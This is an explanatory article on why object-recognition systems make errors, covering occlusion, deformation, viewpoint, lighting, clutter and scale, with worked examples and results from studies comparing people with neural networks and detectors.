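# Why computer vision systems fail: occlusion, deformation, clutter, scale, lighting, and small or mislabelled training sets

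## Why is it hard for a computer to name what is in a picture?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video. One of its central tasks is object recognition, which means naming the things in a photograph and often marking where they are. Photo libraries use it for search, and cars use it to warn of pedestrians. Modern systems make few mistakes on a sharp, well-lit picture of a whole object seen from the usual side. They make more when something hides part of the object, when the object bends or is seen from an unusual angle, is hard to tell apart from its surroundings, or takes up only a few pixels, and when the light is bad. Training a system on too few examples, or on wrongly labelled ones, also causes more errors. These failures happen in ordinary use, with pictures nobody has tampered with.

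### From pixels to labels

A computer receives a digital photograph as a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Seoul National University's *First Approaches for Image Classification*, adapted from the notes for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, uses the example of a cat photograph 248 pixels wide and 400 tall. The photograph contains 297,600 numbers, none of which marks where the cat stops and the background begins.

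A classifier takes a grid of pixel values and assigns the whole image one label from a fixed list. A detector draws a box around each object and labels every box. Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies a cat from pixel values, so programmers train the system to find one. They collect labelled images (the training set), adjust the system until its output fits the labels, and then test it on new images.

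*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, April 2026), a set of Stanford course slides, illustrates the adjustable part with an image of four pixels whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each class, the classifier has one weight per pixel and one constant. The cat score is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1, or −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is a little over 60, so the classifier's answer is "dog". If the label is "cat", the weights are bad, and a formula called the loss measures how bad. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the training set as low as possible.

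A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them. The network that won the field's main competition in 2012 had 60 million weights (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Detectors learn in much the same way, from images on which people have drawn boxes around the objects. In both cases the loss is computed only on the training images, so training does not directly adjust the weights to handle kinds of pictures missing from the set.

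A tiny example shows why it is hard for a computer to name what is in a picture. In a grey image of three rows and four columns, with dark strokes (pixel value 40) on light paper (200), the letters C and O differ only in the pixel that closes the ring.

| | C | O | C in half the light | C moved one pixel right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 40 40 40 200 | 40 40 40 200 | 20 20 20 100 | 200 40 40 40 |
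| Middle row | 40 200 200 200 | 40 200 40 200 | 20 100 100 100 | 200 40 200 200 |
| Bottom row | 40 40 40 200 | 40 40 40 200 | 20 20 20 100 | 200 40 40 40 |
| Sum of differences from the first C | 0 | 160 | 640 | 960 |

Changing the C to an O changes the pixel values by a total of 160. Halving the light changes them by four times as much, and shifting the letter one pixel changes them by six times as much. A simple classifier, nearest neighbour, stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the stored image with the smallest total difference. The dim C differs from the stored C by 640 but from the stored O by only 600, so the classifier labels it an O.

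The same is true of real pictures. Li and colleagues show a portrait with three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all equally far from the original when compared pixel by pixel. Moses, in *Face Recognition*, found that light and viewing direction almost always alter the image of a face more than a change of person does. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, nearest neighbour gets 38.6% right, according to Seoul National University, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people. It matches one horse's head to a red car, presumably because both have a black background. Neural networks do not compare raw pixels, and a simple shift or moderate dimming affects them far less, but they have to learn this tolerance from their training examples.

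### The seven difficulties

The CS231n notes list seven obstacles. TU Delft's *Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2022), another university's copy, has the same wording, so the list is very probably the course's own:

- Viewpoint: an object can face the camera in many ways, and when the camera moves, all the pixels change.
- Scale: members of a class vary in size, in the world as well as in the image.
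- Deformation: many objects are not rigid and can take extreme shapes.
- Occlusion: something covers part of the object, and sometimes only a few pixels of it remain visible.
- Illumination: a change of light has drastic effects on pixel values.
- Background clutter: the object blends into its surroundings.
- Variation within a class: chairs come in many types, each with its own look.

Each of these is a factor of variation, a way images can differ while still showing the same kind of object. According to the notes, a classifier should be invariant to all of them, meaning that its answer stays the same when only such a factor changes. A classifier that reads both the bright and the dim C as a C is invariant to that change of light. It must also stay sensitive to differences between classes. These two requirements conflict, because a system that ignored every one-pixel change could not tell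 C from O.

The factors also combine, so if each of the seven had five levels, a single class would have 78,125 kinds of picture. The best-known training set has at most 1,300 images per class, so a system has to apply what it learned to combinations that were not in its training images.

The list of challenges is older than CS231n, which Stanford described as an entirely new class in 2015. Li, Fergus and Torralba (2007) numbered the same seven challenges in *Recognizing and Learning Object Categories*, a short course at a computer vision conference, and used a Magritte to illustrate occlusion and a Klimt to illustrate clutter. They had also taught a version of the course in 2005, according to *Visual Object Recognition and Retrieval*, the page of a later tutorial. The 2026 CS231n slides have no slide for scale and add one for context.

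Several of the items that the course presents as obstacles for machines appear earlier still in psychology, as things human vision handles well. Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) starts from the fact that one object can cast endlessly many images on the retina. The object can turn, stand behind foliage, lack a part or be a new model of its kind, and people still name it quickly, with rare exceptions. Biederman proposed that human vision breaks objects into at most 36 sorts of simple volume, such as blocks and cylinders, whose edges have properties that survive a change of viewpoint. Recovering two or three of these volumes would be enough to recognise an object. His facts cover viewpoint, occlusion and variation within a class, but not lighting, scale or deformation. The Stanford list shares some of this subject matter, but no borrowing is documented, and the 2007 course cites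 him only on how many categories exist.

### Test sets and scores

Most measurements of these difficulties use two collections of photographs. One of them, ImageNet, holds 14,197,122 images sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words. The name "ImageNet" usually refers to the subset that Russakovsky and colleagues used for a yearly competition. This subset has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (tuning a system before the final test) and 100,000 for testing. The classes are narrow and include 120 breeds of dog. Paid online workers voted to confirm each image's single label, but some labels are wrong. The objects tend to be large, filling 35.8% of the picture in the average class.

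COCO (Common Objects in Context) was a response to such tidy photographs. A web search for "bike" returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the image. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) suspected that recognition systems did well on these views and badly on others. They searched instead for pairs such as "dog + car", which brought up crowded everyday scenes. Workers then outlined every object of 91 types that a four-year-old would know. The dataset has 2.5 million outlined objects in 328,000 images, or 7.7 per image, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet. The version in common use has 80 categories and 1.5 million objects, according to *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). COCO is mainly used to test detectors, and it too contains labelling errors.

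The basic score for a classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first answer matches the recorded label. The ImageNet competition mainly used top-5 error, which allows five answers per image and counts a mistake only if none of them matches the label. It allowed several answers because each image had only one label but could show several objects. For example, a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple.

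A test of a detector must also measure how well it locates objects. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A box of 20 by 20 pixels that contains an object of 10 by 10 scores 100/400, or 0.25, and fails the usual threshold of 0.5. Average precision (AP) combines recall, the share of objects the detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are right, by averaging precision over the levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain two cats and the detector returns three boxes that, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second, so AP is about 0.83. A stricter IoU threshold lowers AP for the same boxes unless they fit tightly.

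*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the classification contest ended. It gives a trained human's error as about 5%. The organisers collected the test images in the same way as the training images, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a system can handle distribution shift, which is a difference between the images it was trained on and those it is used on. For example, a detector trained on daytime streets may have to work at night.

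### Missing information and missing learning

A score counts errors without sorting them by cause. Some errors occur because the image has lost the information needed to name the object, and others because the system has not learned to use information that is still there. For example, in half the light, the C still has strokes with a pixel value of 20 on paper with a value of 100, so any rule that compares neighbouring pixels can find the gap in the ring. If a system answers "O", it has not learned to use that contrast, and better training may fix this.

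If something covers the one pixel in which the letters differ, the two pictures become identical, and the best any system can do is name the more common letter. If three letters in four are Cs, a quarter of its answers will be wrong however long it trains. Extreme darkness has the same effect. Dividing every pixel value by 500 and rounding to whole numbers turns both letters into twelve zeros. In such cases, only a different image helps, taken from another angle, at a later moment or with a better camera.

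Photographs seldom divide so cleanly, because the surroundings carry information too. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a quill that is mostly hidden, which a person can infer from a few feathers near someone's hand. (Surroundings can also mislead, if a system has picked up a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not in general.)

If a person can name the object from the image alone, the image held enough information and the system's error was a failure of learning. Russakovsky and colleagues compared a human annotator with GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, on 1,500 ImageNet test images. The annotator, who had practised on 500 other images, had a top-5 error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet. Both failed on 30 images, so the annotator was right on about 70 of the roughly 100 that GoogLeNet got wrong. Very small or thin objects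 accounted for 22 of the network's errors and none of the annotator's. Not every error is due to missing information or a failure of learning, though. In 24 of GoogLeNet's errors, the picture contained several listed objects and gave little indication which one was labelled.

A person's failure to label a picture is much weaker evidence about what information the picture contains than a success is. The annotator made 28 errors on fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, often with the animal in clear view, while GoogLeNet made only 7. The pictures contained the information, but the annotator had not learned to use it. A second annotator, who had practised on 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0%, and almost half of those mistakes came from not thinking of the right label. The 5% error rate that textbooks quote for humans matches the score of one well-practised person.

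Viewing time also matters. Those annotators averaged about a minute per image, while laboratory studies allow far less. *LAION-C* (2025) gave 19 people 2.5 seconds for each distorted picture. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed pictures for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then showed them again without a time limit. The effect of a time limit depends on the picture. *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder* (2016) found that accuracy hardly changed when pictures were shown even more briefly. But *What takes the brain so long* (2020) found that people recognised fragments that were barely large enough to identify better with unlimited time than with two seconds, so an error after a brief look is weak evidence that the picture lacked the information needed to name the object.

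The number of classes also changes the task. *LAION-C* gave its participants 16 choices, so a blind guess was right one time in 16, and they did not have to tell apart 120 breeds of dog. With 1,000 classes, a guess is right one time in 1,000, and the annotator has to keep the list in mind. Such details can create or remove a gap between people and machines. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared once they made the conditions more equal.

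People don't always recognise images better than computers do. On 17 sets of distorted images, the best models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) matched or exceeded human accuracy, though the images they got wrong only partly overlapped with those people got wrong. It therefore makes sense to count an image as informative if any observer, human or machine, can reliably name what it shows.

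By that standard, very few ImageNet pictures lack the information needed to name the object. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators label the same 204 images, and at least one of them was right on all but five, two of which had wrong labels. This is weak evidence about pictures from a camera on a dark road, because a picture entered ImageNet only if a convincing majority of workers could see the object in it. That rule kept out most of the pictures that nobody could have named.

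## What happens when part of the object is hidden?

An occluder, meaning whatever stands in front of the object, changes an image in three ways. It removes information about the object by covering part of it. It adds features of its own, such as leaves or fur, which may suggest another class. It also breaks the object's outline, so a cat behind a post appears as two pieces, each with a straight edge that belongs to the post. The added features and broken outline would do little harm to a system that could tell the occluder from the object, but that system would still lack the information from the covered part.

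In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) measured how much an occluder's own features reduce accuracy. They trained a network on clear photographs of 196 types of car, then covered up to 90% of each test photograph with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. Grey and foliage that cover the same area hide the same amount of the car, so any extra loss of accuracy under foliage comes from its appearance. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy far more than grey did. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the network's output. Under grey, these were still the visible parts of the car, but under foliage and rubble they were often the occluder itself. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) had suggested an explanation in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*. Units that respond to fur will respond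 to a cat in front of a bus, whereas a plain patch activates few units of any kind.

People complete a broken outline without trying. They are slow to find a partly covered shape among whole ones, apparently because they perceive the covered shape as whole too. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* found no such effect in the neural network VGG-16. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a model built on VGG-16 also failed to complete hidden shapes in four standard psychological tasks. Both results are weak evidence about current networks because VGG-16 dates from 2014.

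### How networks combine the visible parts

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each output number summarises a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine neighbouring outputs, so units deep in the network respond to large areas. If a post hides part of an animal, the outputs along the post's edge mix post and fur, and later layers use those mixed outputs. Many of these networks finish by averaging over all positions, which gives the covered positions as much weight as the visible ones.

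A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, it computes an attention weight for each pair of patches and replaces each patch's numbers with a weighted average over all the patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so training can make them small for patches that show an occluder. Suppose two visible patches each give "cat" a score of 3 and two covered patches each give it −1. A plain average is 1, but attention weights of 0.45 for each visible patch and 0.05 for each covered one raise the score to 2.6.

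*Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects* (Coggan and Tong, 2024) cites an experiment in which random black patches over half the image cut a convolutional network's accuracy from about 75% to less than 1%. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* reports that transformers did far better than ResNet, a standard convolutional network, when objects were behind thin horizontal lines. In the same test, ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that borrows from transformers, did about as well as the transformers, so their attention mechanism may not be essential for recognising partly hidden objects.

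### People and networks on the same hidden objects

In *Are deep learning models robust to partial object occlusion in visual recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and networks recognise objects that really were partly hidden by other things. The study appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026, but the figures here come from its 2024 preprint. The test, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), consists of about 88,000 pictures of single objects in 23 classes, mostly animals, cropped from video frames. In each picture, the object is either fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden.

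Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks only on unoccluded IRUO images, so the test measures how well recognition learned mostly from whole objects carries over to partly hidden ones. It doesn't show how well the networks would do if they were trained on occluded images.

Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552, which had eight pictures per class at each level. Each person took about an hour, choosing from menus that narrowed from broad categories to single classes, and about seven people labelled each picture. Kassaw and colleagues left out blurred and very small pictures to isolate the effect of occlusion. They also dropped the two people with the lowest scores, which raises the human average a little. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

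| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

Swin-B is a transformer from 2021. ResNeXt-50, VGG-16 and CompositionalNet are convolutional networks, and CompositionalNet has added components for handling occlusion. Mixup augments training data by blending pairs of images.

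From the first column to the last, people's accuracy fell by 14.7 points and Swin-B's by 16.8. The similar drops suggest that missing information explains much of the network's loss. People's lead of 2.8 points in the last column amounts to about five of the 184 pictures, too few to be sure that they were better. Their 80% is also an average over individuals rather than a ceiling, since some may have named pictures that others got wrong.

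The comparison favours the networks in some ways. Each picture is a crop with the object near the middle, so the network did not have to find it. If one cat hides another, a network that labels the front cat is still scored as correct, and IRUO does not record which pictures are like this. The filtered pictures were also easier than the whole test set, on which Swin-B with Mixup scored only 59.7% for objects that were more than half hidden.

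On that larger set, the networks lost similar amounts of accuracy whatever their design. Between the lowest and highest levels of occlusion, Swin-B with Mixup fell by 29.7 points, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 by 32.5 each, and CompositionalNet by 34.6. A network's accuracy on whole objects predicted its rank on partly hidden ones well. Swin-B did best under occlusion mainly because it was the most accurate network overall, so general progress in recognition could plausibly improve recognition of partly hidden objects too.

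### Fences and leaves

The near-tie between people and Swin-B did not hold for every occluder. Kassaw and colleagues call an occluder diffuse if the object shows through many small gaps in it, as with a fence or a bush. They drew grey grids, lines and small squares over unoccluded pictures and compared these with solid grey boxes, but did not test real fences or leaves separately. Swin-B was nearly as accurate as people when boxes hid most of the object, but much less accurate than people under grids and slanting lines. At the heaviest coverage, 70 to 90%, the difference between boxes and diffuse patterns was about 9%.

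A further experiment varied the size of the squares from 1 to 16 pixels. Squares of 4 pixels or less hurt Swin-B more than they hurt people, but squares of 16 pixels produced almost no gap. This may be because Swin-B typically starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If aligned squares of 16 pixels cover a quarter of the picture, three quarters of the patches are untouched, and attention can give the rest little weight. If evenly spaced single pixels cover the same quarter, every patch loses 4 of its 16 pixels, which leaves no intact patches to rely on. Attention maps from a related transformer are consistent with this explanation, as attention to the visible parts faded when the squares shrank. Each of these two experiments used only five people with 50 pictures each, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

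People could still name many of these objects, so the network's extra errors under diffuse occluders are failures of learning or design.

### Why a network built for occlusion came last

CompositionalNet treats an object as an arrangement of parts. It groups the outputs of a convolutional network into clusters that tend to correspond to parts, such as a wheel or a headlight, and learns where each cluster usually appears in each class. At every position in a new picture, it then compares whether the object or an occluder better explains the features there. Positions better explained by an occluder don't count against the class. In principle, this handles both the features an occluder hides and the ones it adds.

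Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier part-based model on 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. Pasted-on cut-outs of animals and furniture usually hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle. The model scored 67.0%, compared with 62.6% for VGG-16 and 50.0% for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. CompositionalNet later did better than Zhu's model on vehicles.

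People scored 93.3% on the same task, but that figure, often cited as evidence of a huge human advantage, leaves out many of their answers. Participants could type any name they liked, and Zhu and colleagues discarded 5,359 of about 24,700 usable answers because they fitted none of the five classes or more than one. Counting all the discarded answers as wrong would lower the human score to about 73%. That would be too harsh, since "vehicle" is a fair answer to a picture of a bus, so the true human advantage lies between those implied by the two scores.

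Kassaw and colleagues suggest that CompositionalNet did badly on IRUO because the scenes and classes are much more varied than in the vehicle test. The scores support this hypothesis. CompositionalNet was 7.6 points behind VGG-16 even with nothing hidden, so much of its deficit is not due to occlusion. A model of where parts belong also suits a car, whose wheels are always under its body, better than a cat, whose paws may be anywhere. In the earlier tests, occluders were pasted onto the pictures, whereas in IRUO the occluder is often another animal, perhaps with the same parts as the target.

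### Training with hidden objects

A common remedy is occlusion augmentation, which covers part of each training image, for example with a grey box, so that the network cannot depend on any single part. CutMix, a related method, fills the covered area with a piece of another training image. On IRUO, neither CutMix nor Mixup helped consistently. For objects more than half hidden, Mixup raised Swin-B's accuracy from 74.4% to 77.2% but lowered ResNeXt-50's from 62.0% to 57.6%.

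The kind of occluder used in training affects how a network handles partly hidden objects. In a 2024 study, Coggan and Tong trained four copies of one network, one on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the others on the same pictures overlaid with plain computer-generated shapes, plain shapes taken from photographs of objects, or those same natural shapes in their original textures. They tested the copies on pictures with nine types of occluder, which 30 people had named after seeing each for a tenth of a second. All three kinds of occlusion training raised accuracy, but only the natural shapes made the network's pattern of successes across occluders more like people's, and adding natural textures increased the similarity. However, the test occluders resembled some training occluders more than others, and Coggan and Tong point out that this resemblance strongly predicted which network was most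 accurate.

Their follow-up, *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* (2026), extended the comparison to both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained with geometric shapes remained vulnerable to natural occluders and resembled the 30 human participants less than networks trained with natural occluders did. Coggan and Tong conclude that people become robust by learning to separate natural objects from one another, and that recognising objects from partial views is not enough. The experiment shows that training a network on objects with parts hidden does not prepare it for occluders that add features of their own. It is weaker evidence about how people learn, because two systems can make similar errors for different reasons. The natural occluders were also cut-outs laid over photographs, without the shadows, depth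 and plausible positions of real ones.

Coggan and Tong also argue that artificial occluders are unsuitable for testing, which seems to contradict IRUO. Kassaw and colleagues found that 14 network configurations ranked in much the same order under boxes, noise and pasted objects as under real occluders. However, their statistical test only ruled out that the rankings were random. ViT-B, an early transformer, came eighth when real occluders hid up to half the object and last under every artificial occluder. Artificial occluders were also much easier for the best network, Swin-B with Mixup, which scored 88.2% when white boxes hid up to half the object but 76.0% when real occluders did. A box test can therefore help to choose between networks that have never trained on boxes, but it gives a poor estimate of accuracy in use. It would probably also make a network that had trained on boxes look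 better than it is.

*OASIC* removes the features that an occluder adds to an image. It marks the regions that look unlike any part of an unobstructed car, paints them grey, estimates how much of the image they cover and passes the result to a network trained for that degree of coverage. Averaged over all degrees of coverage, this scored 18.5 points higher than a network trained on cars behind foliage and 23.7 points higher than one trained on unobstructed cars. Gijzen and colleagues recovered those points without revealing any hidden pixels, so missing evidence had not caused that loss of accuracy. They tested only cars with pasted occluders, and the method needs unobstructed reference pictures of the objects.

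### When networks beat people

In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) found that several networks classified partly covered pictures more accurately than people did, which seems to contradict the human advantage found in older studies. They covered ImageNet photographs with randomly placed circles, leaving between 7% and 100% of the picture visible, and had 27 people and 24 networks choose among 16 categories. The clearest cases were vision-language models, although all the networks had also trained on ImageNet labels.

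People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The result therefore shows that networks can outperform people who see a picture briefly, and Tousi and colleagues say the short viewing time may explain this. In IRUO, people had about 18 seconds per picture, so its results are a better guide to how much information a picture holds. Brief viewing is a fairer comparison for studying what human vision does before a second look.

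The experiment also can't show that language caused the advantage. A vision-only network trained on more than 100 million images beat people too, while the performance of vision-only networks with less training data fell steeply. The amount and variety of data may explain part of the advantage. Vision-language models made errors that people also make, such as confusing dogs with bears and trucks with cars. Many vision-only networks were in effect classifying the occluder, drifting towards "clock" and "bottle" whatever the picture showed. Tousi and colleagues note that the visual features of these classes resemble the circular masks.

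Naming a covered object in a photograph is also easier than finding one in a scene. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3, three recent systems that find objects from a text description, in cluttered scenes for robot arms. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of their confident detections landed on the right object. Grounding DINO's confidence had no correlation with visibility (0.00), so it could not be used to tell when an object was hidden.

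### How a detector deletes a correct box

In a crowd, a detector can find a person and then discard their box. Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, and repeats with the most confident remaining box. It works as long as heavily overlapping boxes belong to the same object.

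Suppose one person stands behind another. Each has a correct box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the rear person's box is 10 pixels further right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. If the front person's box has the higher confidence score, a threshold of 0.5 deletes the rear person's box, and a threshold of 0.7 keeps it. But suppose the detector has also put a duplicate box on the front person, 12 pixels too far left. Its IoU with the correct box is 2,800/5,200, or 0.54, so a threshold of 0.7 also keeps the duplicate, which counts as a false detection. No threshold can delete the duplicate and keep the rear person's box, because the duplicate overlaps the front person's correct box less than the rear person's box does.

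Confidence scores can make occlusion errors worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *DensePed-Lite* that when only a pedestrian's head is visible, a detector may give a box a high score for containing a person even though its estimate of how far the body extends is uncertain. The detector can then keep that badly placed box and discard a better one. When they lowered the scores of boxes with uncertain edges, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose by 1.7 points on CityPersons, a set of German street scenes.

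*Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) reports gains of about 1 to 2 points of AP from adapting suppression to crowd density on CrowdHuman, a dataset with about 23 people per image. Many newer detectors, as *CrowdQuery* (2025) describes, learn to produce one box per object and skip suppression. When *Order Matters* (2026) added suppression to detectors on CrowdHuman, a threshold of 0.7 lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while looser thresholds raised it by 0.1 to 0.2. These small effects suggest that suppression causes only some of the detection errors in crowds.

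### Pedestrians

Computer vision systems often miss people who are mostly hidden. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on KITTI, a set of German road scenes. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. *GateTrace* (2026) reports that in one crowd video sequence, a tracking system correctly counted 568 of 572 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 104 of 136 by people who were mostly hidden.

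*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons. The score is the miss rate averaged over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The best detector, F2DNet, scored 8.7% for people at least 65% visible and 32.6% for those less visible. Another, CSP, scored 11.0% and 49.3%. The usual headline score excludes the less visible group, which includes some people standing directly in front of the car.

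Which part is hidden also matters. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, each with labels for 17 points on the body. Miss rates were on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the legs or hips was hidden, 12.2 higher for the arms and shoulders, and 4.7 higher for the head. Parked cars typically hide the legs and hips. The figure for the head probably understates the effect of covering it, because the labels also count a point as hidden when the person's own body blocks it, as with the eyes of someone facing away.

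The detectors differed greatly on these pictures. When a point on the legs or hips was hidden, the miss rate rose by about 6 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on pedestrians, and by about 31 for the general-purpose YOLOv12-X. The comparison leaves out false alarms, and this omission may favour Cascade R-CNN. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that many of the missed pedestrians could be recognised from their visible parts, and that the weaker detectors had not learned to use those parts.

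Onyenweaku and colleagues found that occlusion augmentation raised AP by 4.1 points on the hard cases in KITTI but brought no improvement on CityPersons. They turned instead to detecting when a pedestrian is partly hidden, so that a vehicle or robot can be more cautious. Their method compares two estimates of the person's distance. One comes from the height of the person's bounding box and hardly changes when something covers their legs, provided that the box still spans the whole body. The other comes from a depth estimate of the same image and uses the nearest surface inside the box, which may belong to the occluder. For one pedestrian, the estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres. When one heavily occluded pedestrian from KITTI was compared with one fully visible one, the estimates disagreed more for the occluded pedestrian about 91% of the time. The method needs no occlusion labels, but it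 works only after the detector has found the person.

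## Why do bent shapes and unusual angles confuse recognition?

A cat's outline in a photograph can change even when nothing covers the cat. If the cat curls up, the distances between its head, paws and tail change, which is called deformation. If it turns round without changing posture, its pose changes, and if the photographer walks round it, the viewpoint changes. In both cases those distances stay the same, but the photograph shows another side of the cat. Both changes can give the same view of the cat, although moving the camera also changes the background.

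Some views lose information. A pencil seen exactly end-on looks like a small disc, and no amount of training will let a network tell it from the end of a wooden rod. A curled cat may hide its own face and paws, much as an object in front of it would. Most bends and turns leave enough information to recognize the object, but networks often fail to use it.

### Shifts, turns and bends

Convolution slides the same weights across the whole image, so a pattern gives the same output wherever it appears. For example, a bright bar in a row of seven pixels might have the values 0 0 9 9 0 0 0. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 0 9 0 −9 0 0, with 9 at the bar's left edge and −9 at its right. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the outputs also move one place, to 0 0 9 0 −9 0. A network that then keeps only the largest output gets 9 for both positions.

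In practice the tolerance is only approximate, because most networks discard some outputs between layers to save computation. Keeping every second output, starting with the first, leaves 0 9 −9 for the shifted bar but 0 0 0 for the original, so the original bar disappears. Real networks rarely lose a pattern so completely because they have many overlapping filters, but *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) cites several studies in which shifts, rotations and changes of size reduced accuracy.

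Convolution offers no such help when an object rotates in depth, turning to show another side. A bus 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide spans 10 metres when seen from the side. After it turns 45 degrees, its side spans only 7.1 metres of the view and its front another 1.8. After 90 degrees, the side and its windows are out of sight. A filter that fits a round wheel does not fit the narrow ellipse that the wheel appears as at an angle. The network has to learn filters for both shapes, and learn that both belong to a bus.

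Bending moves each part by a different amount and in a different direction, so no single shift can undo it. Filters for small details may still respond to the ear and paw of a curled-up cat, but later layers may have learned a pattern in which they are further apart. Transformers can compare distant patches directly, but they too have to learn from examples which views and postures belong to the same kind of object, because attention has no built-in operation for turning or bending an object.

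### Detectors with movable parts

Before neural networks became dominant, many detectors were designed to tolerate some bending. The best-known design is the deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed from 2008. It has a coarse template for the whole object and finer templates for its parts, each with an expected position. The detector can look for a part elsewhere, but it subtracts from the match score a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the expected position.

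Suppose the head template scores 2 at its expected position and 9 where the cat's head really is, and the penalty is half the squared distance between them. If the head is three cells away, it scores 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, so the detector uses the true position. If it is five cells away, it scores 9 − 12.5 = −3.5, so the detector uses the expected position instead, even though it is wrong. The model can therefore match a slightly bent cat but not a tightly curled one. To handle turns, the designers gave each class several sets of templates, such as one for cars seen from the side and one for cars seen from the front, because no small movement of the parts turns one view into the other.

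Dai and colleagues brought a related idea into neural networks in 2017 with deformable convolution. An ordinary three-by-three filter reads nine neighbouring positions in a square. Deformable convolution adds a layer that uses the image content to calculate a separate offset for each position, so the nine points can spread along a bent leg. The network learns from its training images how to set the offsets, so they may be wrong for a posture unlike any in those images. Moving the points also can't reveal the far side of an object.

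### Why bending is harder to study than turning

Researchers have much less evidence about true deformation than about viewpoint. Six numbers describe the pose of a rigid object, three for its position and three for its rotation, and a researcher with a 3D model can vary them while keeping everything else fixed. To bend a model of a cat realistically, the researcher also has to set the angles of dozens of joints and work out how the skin and fur move with them.

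Photographs rarely separate the effect of bending from the effect of viewpoint. A curled cat is often asleep on a cushion, seen from above, so posture, viewpoint and background all change together. Even the label "pose", the most common factor in the annotated image set ImageNet-X, does not distinguish a bent body from a turned one. Some experiments scramble an object's parts to test whether a network is sensitive to their arrangement, but scrambling does not reproduce natural bending. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy a current network loses to bending alone. Experiments on rigid objects are much more informative about the effect of viewpoint.

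### Familiar vehicles in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought detailed 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items, such as traffic lights, and rendered them against a plain background. They tested mainly Inception-v3, a convolutional network that scored 77.45% on ImageNet. It named 83.23% of the renders correctly when the objects stood upright at a moderate distance, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle. (The researchers had used this test to help choose the 30 models from about 100, which probably raised the score.)

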